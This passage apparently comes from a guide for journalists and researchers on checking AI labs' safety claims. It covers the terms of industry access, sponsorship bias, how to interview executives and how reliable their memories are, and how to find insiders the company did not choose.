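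The order of publication may also have helped Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the papers on the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. The feed experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which would be an innocent reason to start with them. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation when at least 13 papers were still to come.

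The academics controlled the papers but not how Meta described them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in a statement that the studies added to research showing little evidence that its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought parts of the statement went beyond the findings, and pointed out that nobody serious had blamed social media alone. Meta had wanted to issue the statement before the papers came out, but waited after the academics objected. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Meta also asked Science to add a question mark to its headline "Wired to Split", and the journal replied that its presentation was fair.

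A dispute about the measurements themselves followed in 2024. One of the experiments, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in a chronological feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed during the experiment, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a separate Meta dataset, the paper found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views in an overlapping period. So for part of its run, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of the algorithm.

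If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the ordinary algorithm's share would have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 41% lower. This correction is rough because the changes began weeks into the experiment, the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have masked part of the changes' effect. Still, it suggests that the dispute is more about the size of the result than its direction.

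The original authors stood by their conclusions. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their paper had acknowledged that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the same editor that Meta had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

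The academics controlled the design and the writing, but Meta could still change what they were measuring. Outsiders who test an AI system face the same risk if the lab updates the model or its safeguards partway through. The terms of access should require the lab to keep a dated log of such changes and give it to the outsiders before they write up the results.

### What sponsorship does to research

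Medicine has the best evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second. They had too little data to conclude much about reported harms.

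Measured differences in study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard safeguards against bias, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment), but their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. Some of the gap may arise because companies sponsor studies of products that are more likely to work, although Lundh and colleagues attribute it to sponsorship. The exact ratios probably don't carry over to research on AI labs, but a reader of a lab-funded study should compare its conclusions with its results and not rely on the quality of its methods.

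Industry ties may also affect which questions researchers ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author with recent industry funding, collaboration or employment covered by the journal's rules, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any tie to industry. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit the companies because it directs attention to users, but the data cannot show that industry caused it.

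AI research has similar ties. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing has a conflict of interest. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. Neither paper shows that the funded findings are wrong. But an outsider may have trouble finding an independent expert to review a lab's claims, and should ask candidates about past funding and free access to models as well as current employment.

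### Reporters who depend on access

Journalists rarely take money from the companies they cover, but they can come to depend on conversations with executives. *The Hidden Face of the Media* (Li, 2015) used 132,107 Wall Street Journal articles by 1,404 journalists to test whether an article's tone and new information predicted how a company's next earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. Articles by experienced and well-regarded journalists predicted this better. Articles that quoted company insiders also did, on average. But the experienced journalists lost their advantage if they covered the same company repeatedly or relied mainly on its management.

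This is a correlation, and repeat coverage may differ in other ways. Earnings also provide a clear check within months, which is seldom available for safety claims. The result still supports talking to executives as one group of sources among several.

Executives can punish unfavourable coverage by withdrawing access. Survey data in *Avoiding Bad Press*, a study of relations between chief executives and journalists, supported the hypothesis that executives cut off reporters who write negative stories, and that this deters other reporters. Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists for *Meet the press* (2022). About 22% said they would very likely lose access to management after a negative article, according to LeCompte's *How Financial Journalists Work*. Only a tenth of the journalists contacted replied, so the true share could be quite different.

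Karen Hao's experience with OpenAI fits this pattern. The company let her spend three days at its office in 2019 for a profile in MIT Technology Review. The profile, published in 2020, described a gap between OpenAI's public commitment to openness and its secrecy. The company then refused to speak to her for three years.

Access can also narrow what journalists cover without making them less critical. Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq* compared Iraq war articles by journalists who travelled with military units and journalists who worked independently. Most of the embedded journalists described the horrors of war, but they wrote mainly about what happened to the troops and had little opportunity to report what happened to Iraqi civilians. Outsiders embedded with a lab's safety team might likewise write frankly about the team's problems but never meet the people who overruled it.

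### What cooperation makes possible

Outsiders cannot learn some facts without the company's help. Despite his criticism, Wagner was sure that the academics could not have written a number of their papers without Meta. Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the academic side of that project, made a similar point in a later article with Jenny Allen. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* quotes them as saying that real-world experiments on a platform's features generally require the platform's collaboration, which "rarely happens". Systematic tests on a frontier lab's unreleased model also generally require the lab's collaboration. Outsiders may also be unable to learn an executive's reasons for a decision if the executive won't talk to them.

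Two books published in May 2025 allow a rough comparison of work done with and without a lab's cooperation. Altman gave interviews to Hagey for her book about him, *The Optimist*. OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao's *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. That month, Altman wrote that the company had taken part in only two books, Hagey's and a forthcoming one by Ashlee Vance.

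Both books cover the board's dismissal of Altman, and both report that Sutskever and Murati had each brought the directors concerns about Altman's conduct, an important point that was unclear at the time. The books may agree partly because their authors shared sources. Although Altman cooperated with Hagey, her book includes this damaging material and also reports that senior employees at his first company twice asked its board to remove him. She interviewed more than 250 people, so he was far from her only source.

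The books differ more in subject. Hagey has much more on Altman's family and early career, and Hao has more on people outside the company, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. Some of this difference reflects what each author set out to write, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of access. The New Yorker's investigation combined the two approaches. Its reporters spoke to Altman more than a dozen times and obtained internal memos that he had not given them, so they could print his denials next to the documents.

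### Working without consent

Outsiders who work without the company's permission can choose their own questions, but they may have to work with less data. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on the social network X without the company's cooperation. They paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta studies. Switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed made their views on policy and current events more conservative. The Meta feed experiment could not have found this effect because it only switched the algorithm off.

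The X study depended on a setting that let users choose their feed, and the company could remove that setting. The researchers could see the feeds of only the few hundred participants who agreed to install a browser extension.

AI companies can also close the accounts of independent testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none gave comprehensive protection to outsiders who test models in good faith. The developers' terms of service often prohibited such testing, and companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. The brief recommends a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who follow agreed rules. Before starting, a tester should check whether the company now offers one.

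Critics can also face legal demands. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

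OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer, wrote that Encode's brief supporting part of Musk's case raised fair questions about Encode's funding, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

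OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether Musk, a competitor who was suing it, was paying its critics, but it could have found out with a much narrower request. Whatever the motive, demands for lists of contacts can frighten sources, including those who have nothing to do with Musk. Journalists in many US states have some legal protection against revealing their sources. Researchers and campaigners often have less, so they should consult a lawyer before promising anyone confidentiality.

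### Accepting, renegotiating or refusing

The decision to accept the terms of access depends on whether the access could produce evidence against the company's claim, and whether the outsider could publish that evidence along with the terms.

- **Accept** if both are true, even if the company keeps real secrets or insists on a short review for accuracy and security.
- **Renegotiate** if the outsider could publish freely but is unlikely to find anything unwelcome, for instance because the company has chosen all the interviewees. The request should be specific, such as three named people from the committee or the log of model changes.
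- **Refuse** if the company insists on a veto over findings, secrecy about the terms, or a ban on using other sources.

If renegotiation fails, the outsider can still do the interviews, as long as they come with no restrictions on publishing, and present them as the company's account. The ten interviews in the earlier example could not show how many employees were worried. But an interviewee who had attended a disputed meeting could say who else was there and which documents they had read, and the outsider could check her answer with other people.

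Outsiders should do as much independent work as possible before negotiating. An outsider who already has documents and other witnesses is better placed to turn down a bad offer and can ask precise questions. Meta's researchers reportedly answered such questions truthfully.

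## Interviewing executives, and how far to believe their accounts

An outsider who interviews a lab's chief executive may get half an hour with someone who has given hundreds of interviews. Ma, Seidl and McNulty (2020), in *Challenges and practices of interviewing business elites*, describe four difficulties. Executives have little time, know enough management theory to give textbook answers, are used to running the conversation, and have long practice in protecting their own and their company's image. Good preparation can reduce all four difficulties.

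### Choosing whom to interview

The interviewer starts with a specific decision, such as releasing a model on a particular day, and lists everyone who supplied evidence for it, gave advice, made the decision or could have stopped it. A lab's published rules give some of the job titles. At OpenAI, for example, these would include the CEO, the members of the Safety Advisory Group and the directors on the board's safety committee.

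Choosing interviewees by position misses people who had influence without a senior title, such as an engineer whose judgement the CEO trusts. The interviewer can find them by asking several participants who mattered most, or by asking each interviewee whom to see next. Referrals tend to follow friendships, though, and someone who supported the release will probably suggest others who did. It therefore helps to start with people on different sides of the argument and to ask everyone to name someone who disagreed with them.

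Random sampling is usually the wrong way to choose whom to interview about a lab's decision. In *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, Tansey (2007) argued against using it for process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs the steps that led to an outcome. If eight of a lab's 1,000 employees took part in a decision, a random sample of 30 employees would miss all eight about 78% of the time.

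Whom to interview also depends on the explanation being tested. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, recommend designing both the sample and the questions around that explanation. To find out whether a sales deadline shortened the safety tests, an interviewer would need to talk to whoever set the deadline and whoever ran the tests, since the safety committee's members might know about neither.

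Interviewing executives last is usually best, because the interviewer then has documents and other people's accounts to ask about. The interviewer should still send the request early, because a company that hears about the other interviews first may refuse.

### Getting executives to talk

Cairney and colleagues reviewed the advice on interviewing senior policymakers and argued in May 2026 that the work has become logistically easier but politically harder. Email, video calls and automatic transcription have removed much of the labour. But officials who face inquiries and hostile media coverage have good reasons to avoid strangers, and some have been trained to say as little as possible. Researchers with personal connections therefore have an advantage over others, who may end up interviewing whoever is easiest to reach.

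The reviewers based this argument on earlier literature and their own experience in government settings, and did not measure a trend. It probably still applies to frontier labs. In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's executives have had to testify about their past statements, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has lawyers who worry about what its executives say.

An executive is more likely to accept a short, specific interview request than a general one, especially if it mentions a mutual contact and shows some knowledge of the executive's work. Tone is harder to get right. Cairney and colleagues note that an executive may feel safe with a deferential interviewer and explain things at length, but that getting past the official line takes some challenge. An interviewer can compromise by deferring to the executive's expertise while persistently asking about dates and documents.

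Video calls are easier for executives to schedule, but interviewers who visit in person can see things that nobody planned to show them. Ellinas (2021), in *The Interview Method in Comparative Politics*, describes visiting the headquarters of Golden Dawn, a Greek neo-Nazi party that was presenting itself as more moderate. Crash helmets, riot shields and gas masks lined the corridors. A lab's office is unlikely to reveal as much, but visitors may meet staff whom the press office had not arranged for them to meet.

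### Agreeing on attribution and keeping a record

Before the interview, both sides need to agree on what the interviewer may do with the answers. Evans, in *Elite Interviewing*, a guide for students at William & Mary, distinguishes four levels:

- **On the record:** the interviewer may quote everything and name the speaker.
- **Not for attribution:** the interviewer may quote the speaker but not name them.
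- **On background:** the interviewer may neither quote nor name the speaker.
- **Off the record:** the interviewer may use the answers only for context, or to check other evidence.

Journalists use some of these labels differently. Many would quote someone who spoke "on background" and describe their job, so it is safer to write out in a full sentence what the executive has permitted. An executive who repeats or defends a public safety claim should do so on the record, since an anonymous assurance doesn't commit the company to anything. The executive can then go off the record for a particular answer and come back on the record afterward.

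Academic and journalistic rules also differ on how material can be used after an interview. Widner (2022), in *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, says that her programme at Princeton asks interviewees for permission before using quotations or identifying details, which can make people more willing to talk. She notes that journalists reject this practice because it lets the people who hold the information censor it. A researcher bound by such a rule should find out before the interview whether it would give executives a veto.

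In Cairney and colleagues' experience, policymakers usually agree to be recorded if they are assured of confidentiality and can stop the recording for some answers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. If the executive refuses, the interviewer can take brief notes and write them up immediately afterwards. Evans does this in the nearest stairwell or cafeteria, and puts quotation marks only around words he is sure of. The interviewer can also email the executive to confirm a crucial date or phrase, which can recover some of the accuracy lost without a recording.

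Evans also recommends testing the questions on one or two people first. A former employee of the lab would be ideal, because they could point out words the company uses differently. For instance, the interviewer might take "release" to mean the public launch, while staff take it to mean the first internal use.

### Asking about events and paperwork

Executives can answer broad questions without giving specifics. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, distinguish between questions about facts, questions about interpretations, and questions that have no factual answer. Two managers may agree that their industry grew by 10% in a year, but one calls this "dynamic" and the other "static" because they are used to different rates. The same thing would happen if an interviewer asked two executives whether their testing was "thorough".

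| Broad question | Question about an event or a record |
|---|---|
| Does safety come first here? | When did a test result last delay a release, and by how many days? |
| Was the testing thorough? | How many days did the testers have with the final version? |
| Did the safety committee support the release? | What did the committee's written recommendation say? |
| Do you welcome dissent? | Who objected to this release, and how did you reply? |

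Someone could check every answer to the questions on the right. If an executive answered falsely, the answer would conflict with a schedule, a document or another person's memory.

Mentioning when something happened can also improve the answer. Widner describes two interviews from late 2015 about the American military's help during the Ebola outbreak in Liberia. One interviewee, asked how useful the military had been for logistics, called it irrelevant because the epidemic had ended before its treatment centres were ready. In the other interview, the interviewer first mentioned August and September 2014, when cases were rising fast. This interviewee recalled forecasts of more than a million infections, said the military had prepared for that, and described the boost to public morale and the troops' refusal to enter affected areas. Widner credits the time reference for the fuller answer. The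 two interviewees may have known different things, but the interviewer asked the second one about the situation as it had looked at the time, which is what matters in judging a decision.

A date alone prompts memory much less well than a reminder of an event or place, which is what Widner recommends using. Most people would struggle to say what they were doing in August three years ago. The interviewer should therefore know the date but ask about, for example, "the week after the Hugging Face break-in".

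The wording and order of the questions matter too. Each question should ask about one thing, because "Did the review reduce risk and delay?" may get a single answer to two questions. Early questions can affect later answers. If an interview opens with competition from other labs, the executive may give competition too much weight when explaining the release. Researchers have shown such effects in surveys, and Widner thinks they probably occur in long interviews too, though nobody has studied this in the same way.

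Widner suggests leaving sensitive questions until the interviewer has built some credibility. Waiting is risky with a busy executive, because a talkative one can use up the time. The most important question should therefore come around the middle of the interview.

### A sample sequence

Imagine that a lab released a model on Tuesday 12 May. Its safety committee had met on the previous Friday, and according to the system card, the testers finished a hacking test on the Sunday in between. An interview with the executive who approved the release might go through these questions:

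1. "Could you take me through the days before the release, starting with the committee's meeting on Friday?"
2. "Which of those discussions were you in yourself?"
3. "What did you have in front of you when you made the decision?"
4. "Who wrote it?"
5. "What other options did you consider?"
6. "Who preferred one of those?"
7. "The testers finished the hacking test on Sunday. How did the committee get the result?"
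8. "What result would have made you wait?"
9. "Where did anyone write that down before the test?"
10. "Who might remember this differently?"

The first question is open because executives are used to talking at length and, as Ma and colleagues found, often volunteer examples and raise issues the interviewer had not thought of. The second separates what the executive saw from what others reported. The third and fourth should identify a document and its author, who may be able to say what the summary left out.

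The seventh question raises the apparent contradiction without accusing anyone. The executive might say that the committee saw interim results on Friday, that it met again on Monday, or that it never saw the result. The interviewer can then look for, respectively, a draft with Friday's date, a record of a second meeting, or a committee member who can confirm that the result never arrived. Answers to the eighth question are weak evidence on their own, since anyone can name a strict standard after the test, so the interviewer uses the ninth to ask for a record from before it.

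Neutral encouragement such as "details like these are useful" shows the executive how specific to be without suggesting an answer. The interviewer should also avoid revealing who else has talked. Evans warns that an interviewee who can identify the others will assume that colleagues will be able to identify them too.

### Going back with contradictions

Two accounts that seem to conflict may both be true. One person told Widner's team that the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had persuaded Liberia's president to support a new system for managing the Ebola response. Records put that meeting around 24 August 2014. Someone else said that a CDC team had begun setting up the system in July. On 10 August, the president had appointed someone to run it. Widner suggests that something may have shaken the president's confidence between the appointment and the meeting,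 in which case neither person had to be misremembering the date. To test this, Widner suggests asking each of them what happened in mid-August.

An interviewer should treat the conflicting accounts of what Microsoft released or tested in India the same way. The interviewer could ask both companies which models Microsoft made available there that autumn, on what dates and to how many people, before deciding that either account is wrong. There may have been two episodes, or people may have described one episode in two ways.

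People remember more between interviews, but Widner warns that they may start to embellish. A second interview should start by going over the first account, so that the interviewer can see what has changed and ask why.

### How accurate executives' memories are

Widner cites an estimate by Norman Bradburn and his colleagues that people cannot recall about 20% of critical details after one year and 60% after five. Anyone who talks today about OpenAI's December 2022 board meeting is recalling events from four years ago.

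In the best-known test on executives, *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases, the later account did not match the original report, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic, and he suggested that they came either from faulty memory or from attempts to put past behaviour in a positive light. The study could not separate the two.

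Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". In their view, retrospective reports are usable if the questions are reliable and valid. An unreliable questionnaire can create disagreement even when nobody has forgotten anything. For example, a questionnaire that sorts strategies into four types might pick the right one 80% of the time. If its errors are random, two reports on a strategy that hasn't changed will disagree about 35% of the time. If the first report is certainly right, as Golden's validation was meant to ensure, they will disagree 20% of the time. On these invented figures, a poor questionnaire could explain a good part of Golden's 58%, but not all of it.

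In *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, Golden (1997) replied that his critics, Miller and colleagues, had not fully represented important aspects of his work. He also disputed their suggestion that he had scared researchers away from retrospective accounts, and thought researchers had perhaps just become more careful. The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests, since Miller and colleagues also advise against using retrospective reports indiscriminately.

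Golden's executives had to characterise a whole strategy, which takes judgement, so neither result means that 58% of what an executive says about the past is false. People do better with plain facts. *Can Retrospective Reports Provide Accurate Job History Information?* compared older adults' memories of whether they had been working at various times with what they had reported at those times, and about 83% matched. The match was partly due to the answers being only yes or no, so many guesses would have been right. Even so, the finding supports asking an executive whether she attended a meeting before asking what the company's approach to risk was.

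People also tend to remember what reflects well on them. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, a paper on golfers, cites a study in which students correctly recalled 89% of their A grades from school but only 29% of their Ds. A chief executive may similarly remember a release he delayed better than those he hurried, without intending to mislead.

Executives can also be wrong about the present. Starbuck and Mezias describe two studies from the 1970s that compared managers' views of how stable their markets were with figures from company accounts and industry statistics. One covered 102 managers in 22 firms, and the other covered 51 division heads in one conglomerate. The correlations were all weak or close to zero, and more were negative than positive. As the researchers suspected, the figures may have been a poor measure of what the managers meant by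 stability. Starbuck and Mezias also cite a review that found that people of higher status generally have more favourable views of their own organisations.

Starbuck later summarised some of his results on a slide, *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*. Among executives studying for an MBA, 35% were very accurate, with errors below 11%. Another 35% gave figures at least 75% too low, and 24% gave figures at least 200% too high. Experience in the job didn't reduce the errors. An interviewer who wants to know how many people work on safety, or how much computing power they use, should therefore ask the executive to name the person who keeps the figures.

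### Whether executives know their own reasons

People can remember a decision perfectly and still be wrong about what caused it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Only 12% chose the pair on the far left, while 40% chose the one on the far right. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

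Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory and mistake this for direct knowledge of their own minds. They accepted that such explanations are often correct, particularly when the real cause is obvious. Choosing stockings is also very different from making a release decision that takes weeks and leaves a trail of arguments. But the experiment suggests checking an executive's account against the pattern across several decisions. No shopper could have reported that the stockings' position affected their choice, yet the effect was easy to see across 52 choices. Similarly, an executive may sincerely say that test results determined when a model came out. If the company's last six releases all came within days of a competitor's, whatever the tests showed, the interviewer has good reason to doubt that account.

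In *Talk Is Cheap*, the sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argued that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and that many researchers who use interviews and surveys ignore this. They used the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring how people behave in real situations from what they say about it. They preferred ethnography, in which the researcher watches people act.

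Several sociologists replied. Tavory's *Interviews and Inference* (2020) summarises Stephen Vaisey's response, *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014), as arguing that the correlation between what people say and what they later do is imperfect but still relatively high. In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014), Lamont and Swidler called the concern about whether attitudes match behaviour misguided, because interviews have other strengths, and urged researchers to combine methods. Cerulo also wanted to moderate the criticism in *Reassessing the Problem* (2014).

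Jerolmack and Khan's warning matters more to an outsider checking a safety claim than to most sociologists. The replies defend interviews largely as a way to learn how people understand their lives, and a correlation across many people is weak evidence about one executive under commercial pressure. When a chief executive says that he would stop a dangerous training run, the interviewer learns what he believes, or wants others to believe, about himself. His actions the last time a test result threatened a deadline are better evidence of what he would do.

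### The missile crisis memoirs and the tapes

Researchers can rarely compare senior people's recollections of a crisis with a recording of it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an exception, because President Kennedy secretly taped most of the meetings in which his advisers debated how to respond to the Soviet missiles. Participants published memoirs and gave interviews for decades before historians could hear most of the tapes in the 1990s.

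In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012), Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library, compared participants' memoirs of the crisis with the tapes of their meetings. The most influential memoir was *Thirteen Days*, by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. It portrays him as a steady opponent of military attack, but Stern found from the tapes that he was often among the more aggressive advisers. On the first day he wondered aloud whether the United States could use an incident at its Guantánamo base, or the sinking of a ship, as a reason to invade. Robert Kennedy also wrote that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had often missed the meetings, but the tapes show that Rusk attended nearly all of them.

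The book's most important omission was deliberate. Robert Kennedy had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. When Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, edited the book after its author's death, he removed the explicit account of this bargain, which was still secret. He admitted this in 1989. For 20 years, readers who trusted the memoir were misled about how the crisis ended.

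The tapes also have gaps. On the evening of 27 October, the president and a small group of advisers agreed on what his brother would tell the ambassador about Turkey, in a meeting that nobody recorded. Historians know about it largely because participants, including national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, eventually described it. The president also knew when the tape was running. A lab's chat messages and meeting transcripts will have the same weakness, because people who expect their words to be read later may have the most important conversation in person.

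### Four ways an account can go wrong

These cases involve several different problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

| Problem | What it may look like | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Vague dates and a muddled order, for good and bad news alike | Reminders of surrounding events, papers from the time, a second interview |
| Self-justification | A sincere story in which the speaker was wiser than the records suggest | What the speaker wrote at the time, and witnesses with different interests |
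| Rehearsed message | Phrases from a press release, or an answer to some other question | A request for one example, then the same question in different words |
| Deliberate deception | A specific statement that conflicts with a record the speaker had seen | Independent records, which the interviewer collects first and shows last |

Showing an executive the minutes of a meeting helps if she has forgotten it, but if she intends to deceive, she learns what the interviewer knows and can fit her story around it. It is better to ask for her unaided account first and then show her the minutes. She should then get a fair chance to correct herself, because even an honest person's unaided account may contain many errors.

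Interviewers learn very little from their sense of whether an executive is being honest, and should not rely on it. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Rehearsed messages are probably the most common problem in interviews with chief executives, though they may be entirely true. Ma and colleagues suggest treating them as evidence of how executives want others to see a decision. If a company told its staff that a delay was a safety measure but told its investors that it was a technical problem, it is worth asking why the two accounts differ.

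### The New Yorker's interviews with Altman

David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, interviewed Altman for the radio in 2023. He recalled on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that it had been "like interviewing a cloud". In the clip he played, he asked Altman what change was coming "in the much broader sense", and Altman replied that people would have more powerful tools. Remnick asked for concrete terms, but there are no documents to check a prediction against, so Altman could safely have given almost any answer.

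Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote the magazine's 2026 investigation, spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They also had a year, internal memos and interviews with more than 100 people who knew him, so we can't tell from the comparison with Remnick how much the repeated interviews themselves contributed. The comparison still shows what an interviewer can do with specific allegations and time for follow-up interviews.

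Some of the resulting replies narrowed the disputes. Critics told the reporters that OpenAI's leaders had once considered offering advanced AI to rival world powers and playing them against each other. According to Farrow, the company responded that this was just one of many ideas it had considered for a time. OpenAI accepted that the discussion took place but disputed its importance. Altman responded similarly to a much smaller allegation. Colleagues remembered him claiming to be a champion table tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office, and he said the claim had probably been a joke.

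In these conversations, Altman also acknowledged that his tendency to please people had caused problems, and said that he had changed. He probably would not have said this in a single interview. Farrow found him more sincere than expected, and came to think that the harshest descriptions of him were wrong. Farrow may have been right, since he had far more evidence than most people. But both reporters also describe Altman as exceptionally good at telling people what they want to hear, and he could do the same with an interviewer, so more conversations with him can't settle whether his candour was real.

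Comparing what Altman told different audiences could help check his account. Marantz gave an example from early 2026, when Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Altman said publicly that OpenAI stood with Anthropic on those limits while he was privately negotiating for the same contract. The statement and the negotiation are compatible if he was seeking the contract with the same limits. An interviewer could ask him how he worded the limits he proposed to the Pentagon, and when he proposed them.

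An executive asked about a specific allegation often says he does not recall it. How much this means depends on how memorable the event would have been. A chief executive could easily forget one remark about a committee's approval, so he might give this answer whether or not he made it. He would be much less likely to forget dissolving the committee. Given the estimates of how fast people forget details, "I don't recall" is often an honest answer about something from several years ago. When Starbuck questioned people at one very large firm, between 40% and 80% said they didn't know.

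If an executive says he does not recall an event, the interviewer can ask whether he disputes the other person's account, what he would normally have done in that situation, and who would have been with him. At the next meeting, the interviewer can bring a message or calendar entry and ask again. The write-up should say that he did not recall the event. It would be false to write that he denied it, or that he did not dispute the other person's account if nobody asked him.

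Some executives remember every favourable detail of a week and none of the unfavourable ones. This is sometimes evasion, but it can also be ordinary forgetting, as with the students who forgot their D grades. It is stronger evidence of evasion if the executive had earlier described the unfavourable events in detail, for example in a message or under oath.

### What executives know best

Executives are often the only source for which options they rejected and how they understood the evidence. They can also explain the purpose of an action that outsiders would misread. When Ma and colleagues asked one new chief executive about the changes he had made to his firm, he said that a new CEO has to change something, at least symbolically, even when everything is going well, because otherwise nobody will take him seriously. A researcher with only the announcements would probably have looked for problems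 the changes were meant to solve. A new safety committee at a frontier lab might have a similar explanation.

Directors can be just as informative about how power works in practice. Ma and colleagues describe a study based on interviews with 108 non-executive directors of large British companies. The interviews showed that directors' influence varied and took several forms between the two extremes earlier writers had portrayed, boards controlled by management and boards that decided strategy. Only people who have served on OpenAI's board or dealt with it can say whether a director who wanted to reverse a release decision would have had the information, time and support to do so.

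An executive's answer on the record is valuable even if it later proves false, because it commits the company to a version of events. If she says that the committee saw the hacking result on Monday, a document that turns up a year later could be used to prove her wrong, which would be impossible if she had said only that the company takes hacking risks seriously.

Admissions generally deserve more weight than reassurances. Widner cites the political scientist Andrew Bennett's advice to trust people more when they offer evidence that makes them look bad. Executives know this too, and a small confession can make the rest of an interview more believable than it should be. An admission is most useful when it is specific and damaging to the speaker, as when a chief executive says he overruled the head of testing to meet a launch date. The head of testing can then confirm it or describe a different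 disagreement.

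## Finding insiders the company did not choose

The company may never offer an interview with the head of testing or anyone else who could contradict its executives, so outsiders need their own way to find such people.

### Building the list

Companies publish many of the names. Research papers list their authors, and system cards often credit contributors and outside testers. An outsider can copy these names with their dates and mark the people who worked at the company when it made the decision. Comparing the credits for two successive models also shows whose names no longer appear. Some of those people will have changed teams, but others will have left the company and may be freer to talk.

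| Group | Where to find names | What they probably know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and system card contributors | Papers, system cards, conference talks | What the tests found | Most still work there, and may not know what executives did with the results |
| Former staff | Old author lists, networking sites, resignation posts | How decisions worked until they left | Their knowledge ages, and an exit agreement may bind them |
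| Former directors | Company announcements, court records, nonprofit tax filings | What management told the board | They saw little of the daily work |
| Contractors and outside testers | System cards, contractors' own websites | How much time and access they had | They saw one part, and may want more work |
| Business partners | Announcements, contracts that emerge in court | Joint reviews and shared records | They have money at stake |

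In the dispute over the GPT-4 approvals, for example, the Microsoft members of the joint safety committee would be worth finding because OpenAI never employed them. But Microsoft was a large investor in OpenAI, so they had a conflict of interest.

Outside researchers who write papers with lab staff are easy to overlook as sources. Gioino reported that Chan and his GovAI colleague Sam Manning had just published a paper with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Chan told reporters that running models without safeguards was "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but he didn't cite a specific case. Co-authors may know a lab's senior people well without having direct knowledge of a particular decision, so it helps to ask how they learned each thing they say.

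### Reaching people who are content

Worried employees are more likely to answer a stranger's message than contented ones, who mostly have no reason to reply and can get into trouble for talking without permission, whatever they say. An outsider who relies on the press office will hear too little criticism, but one who interviews everyone who replies will tend to hear too much.

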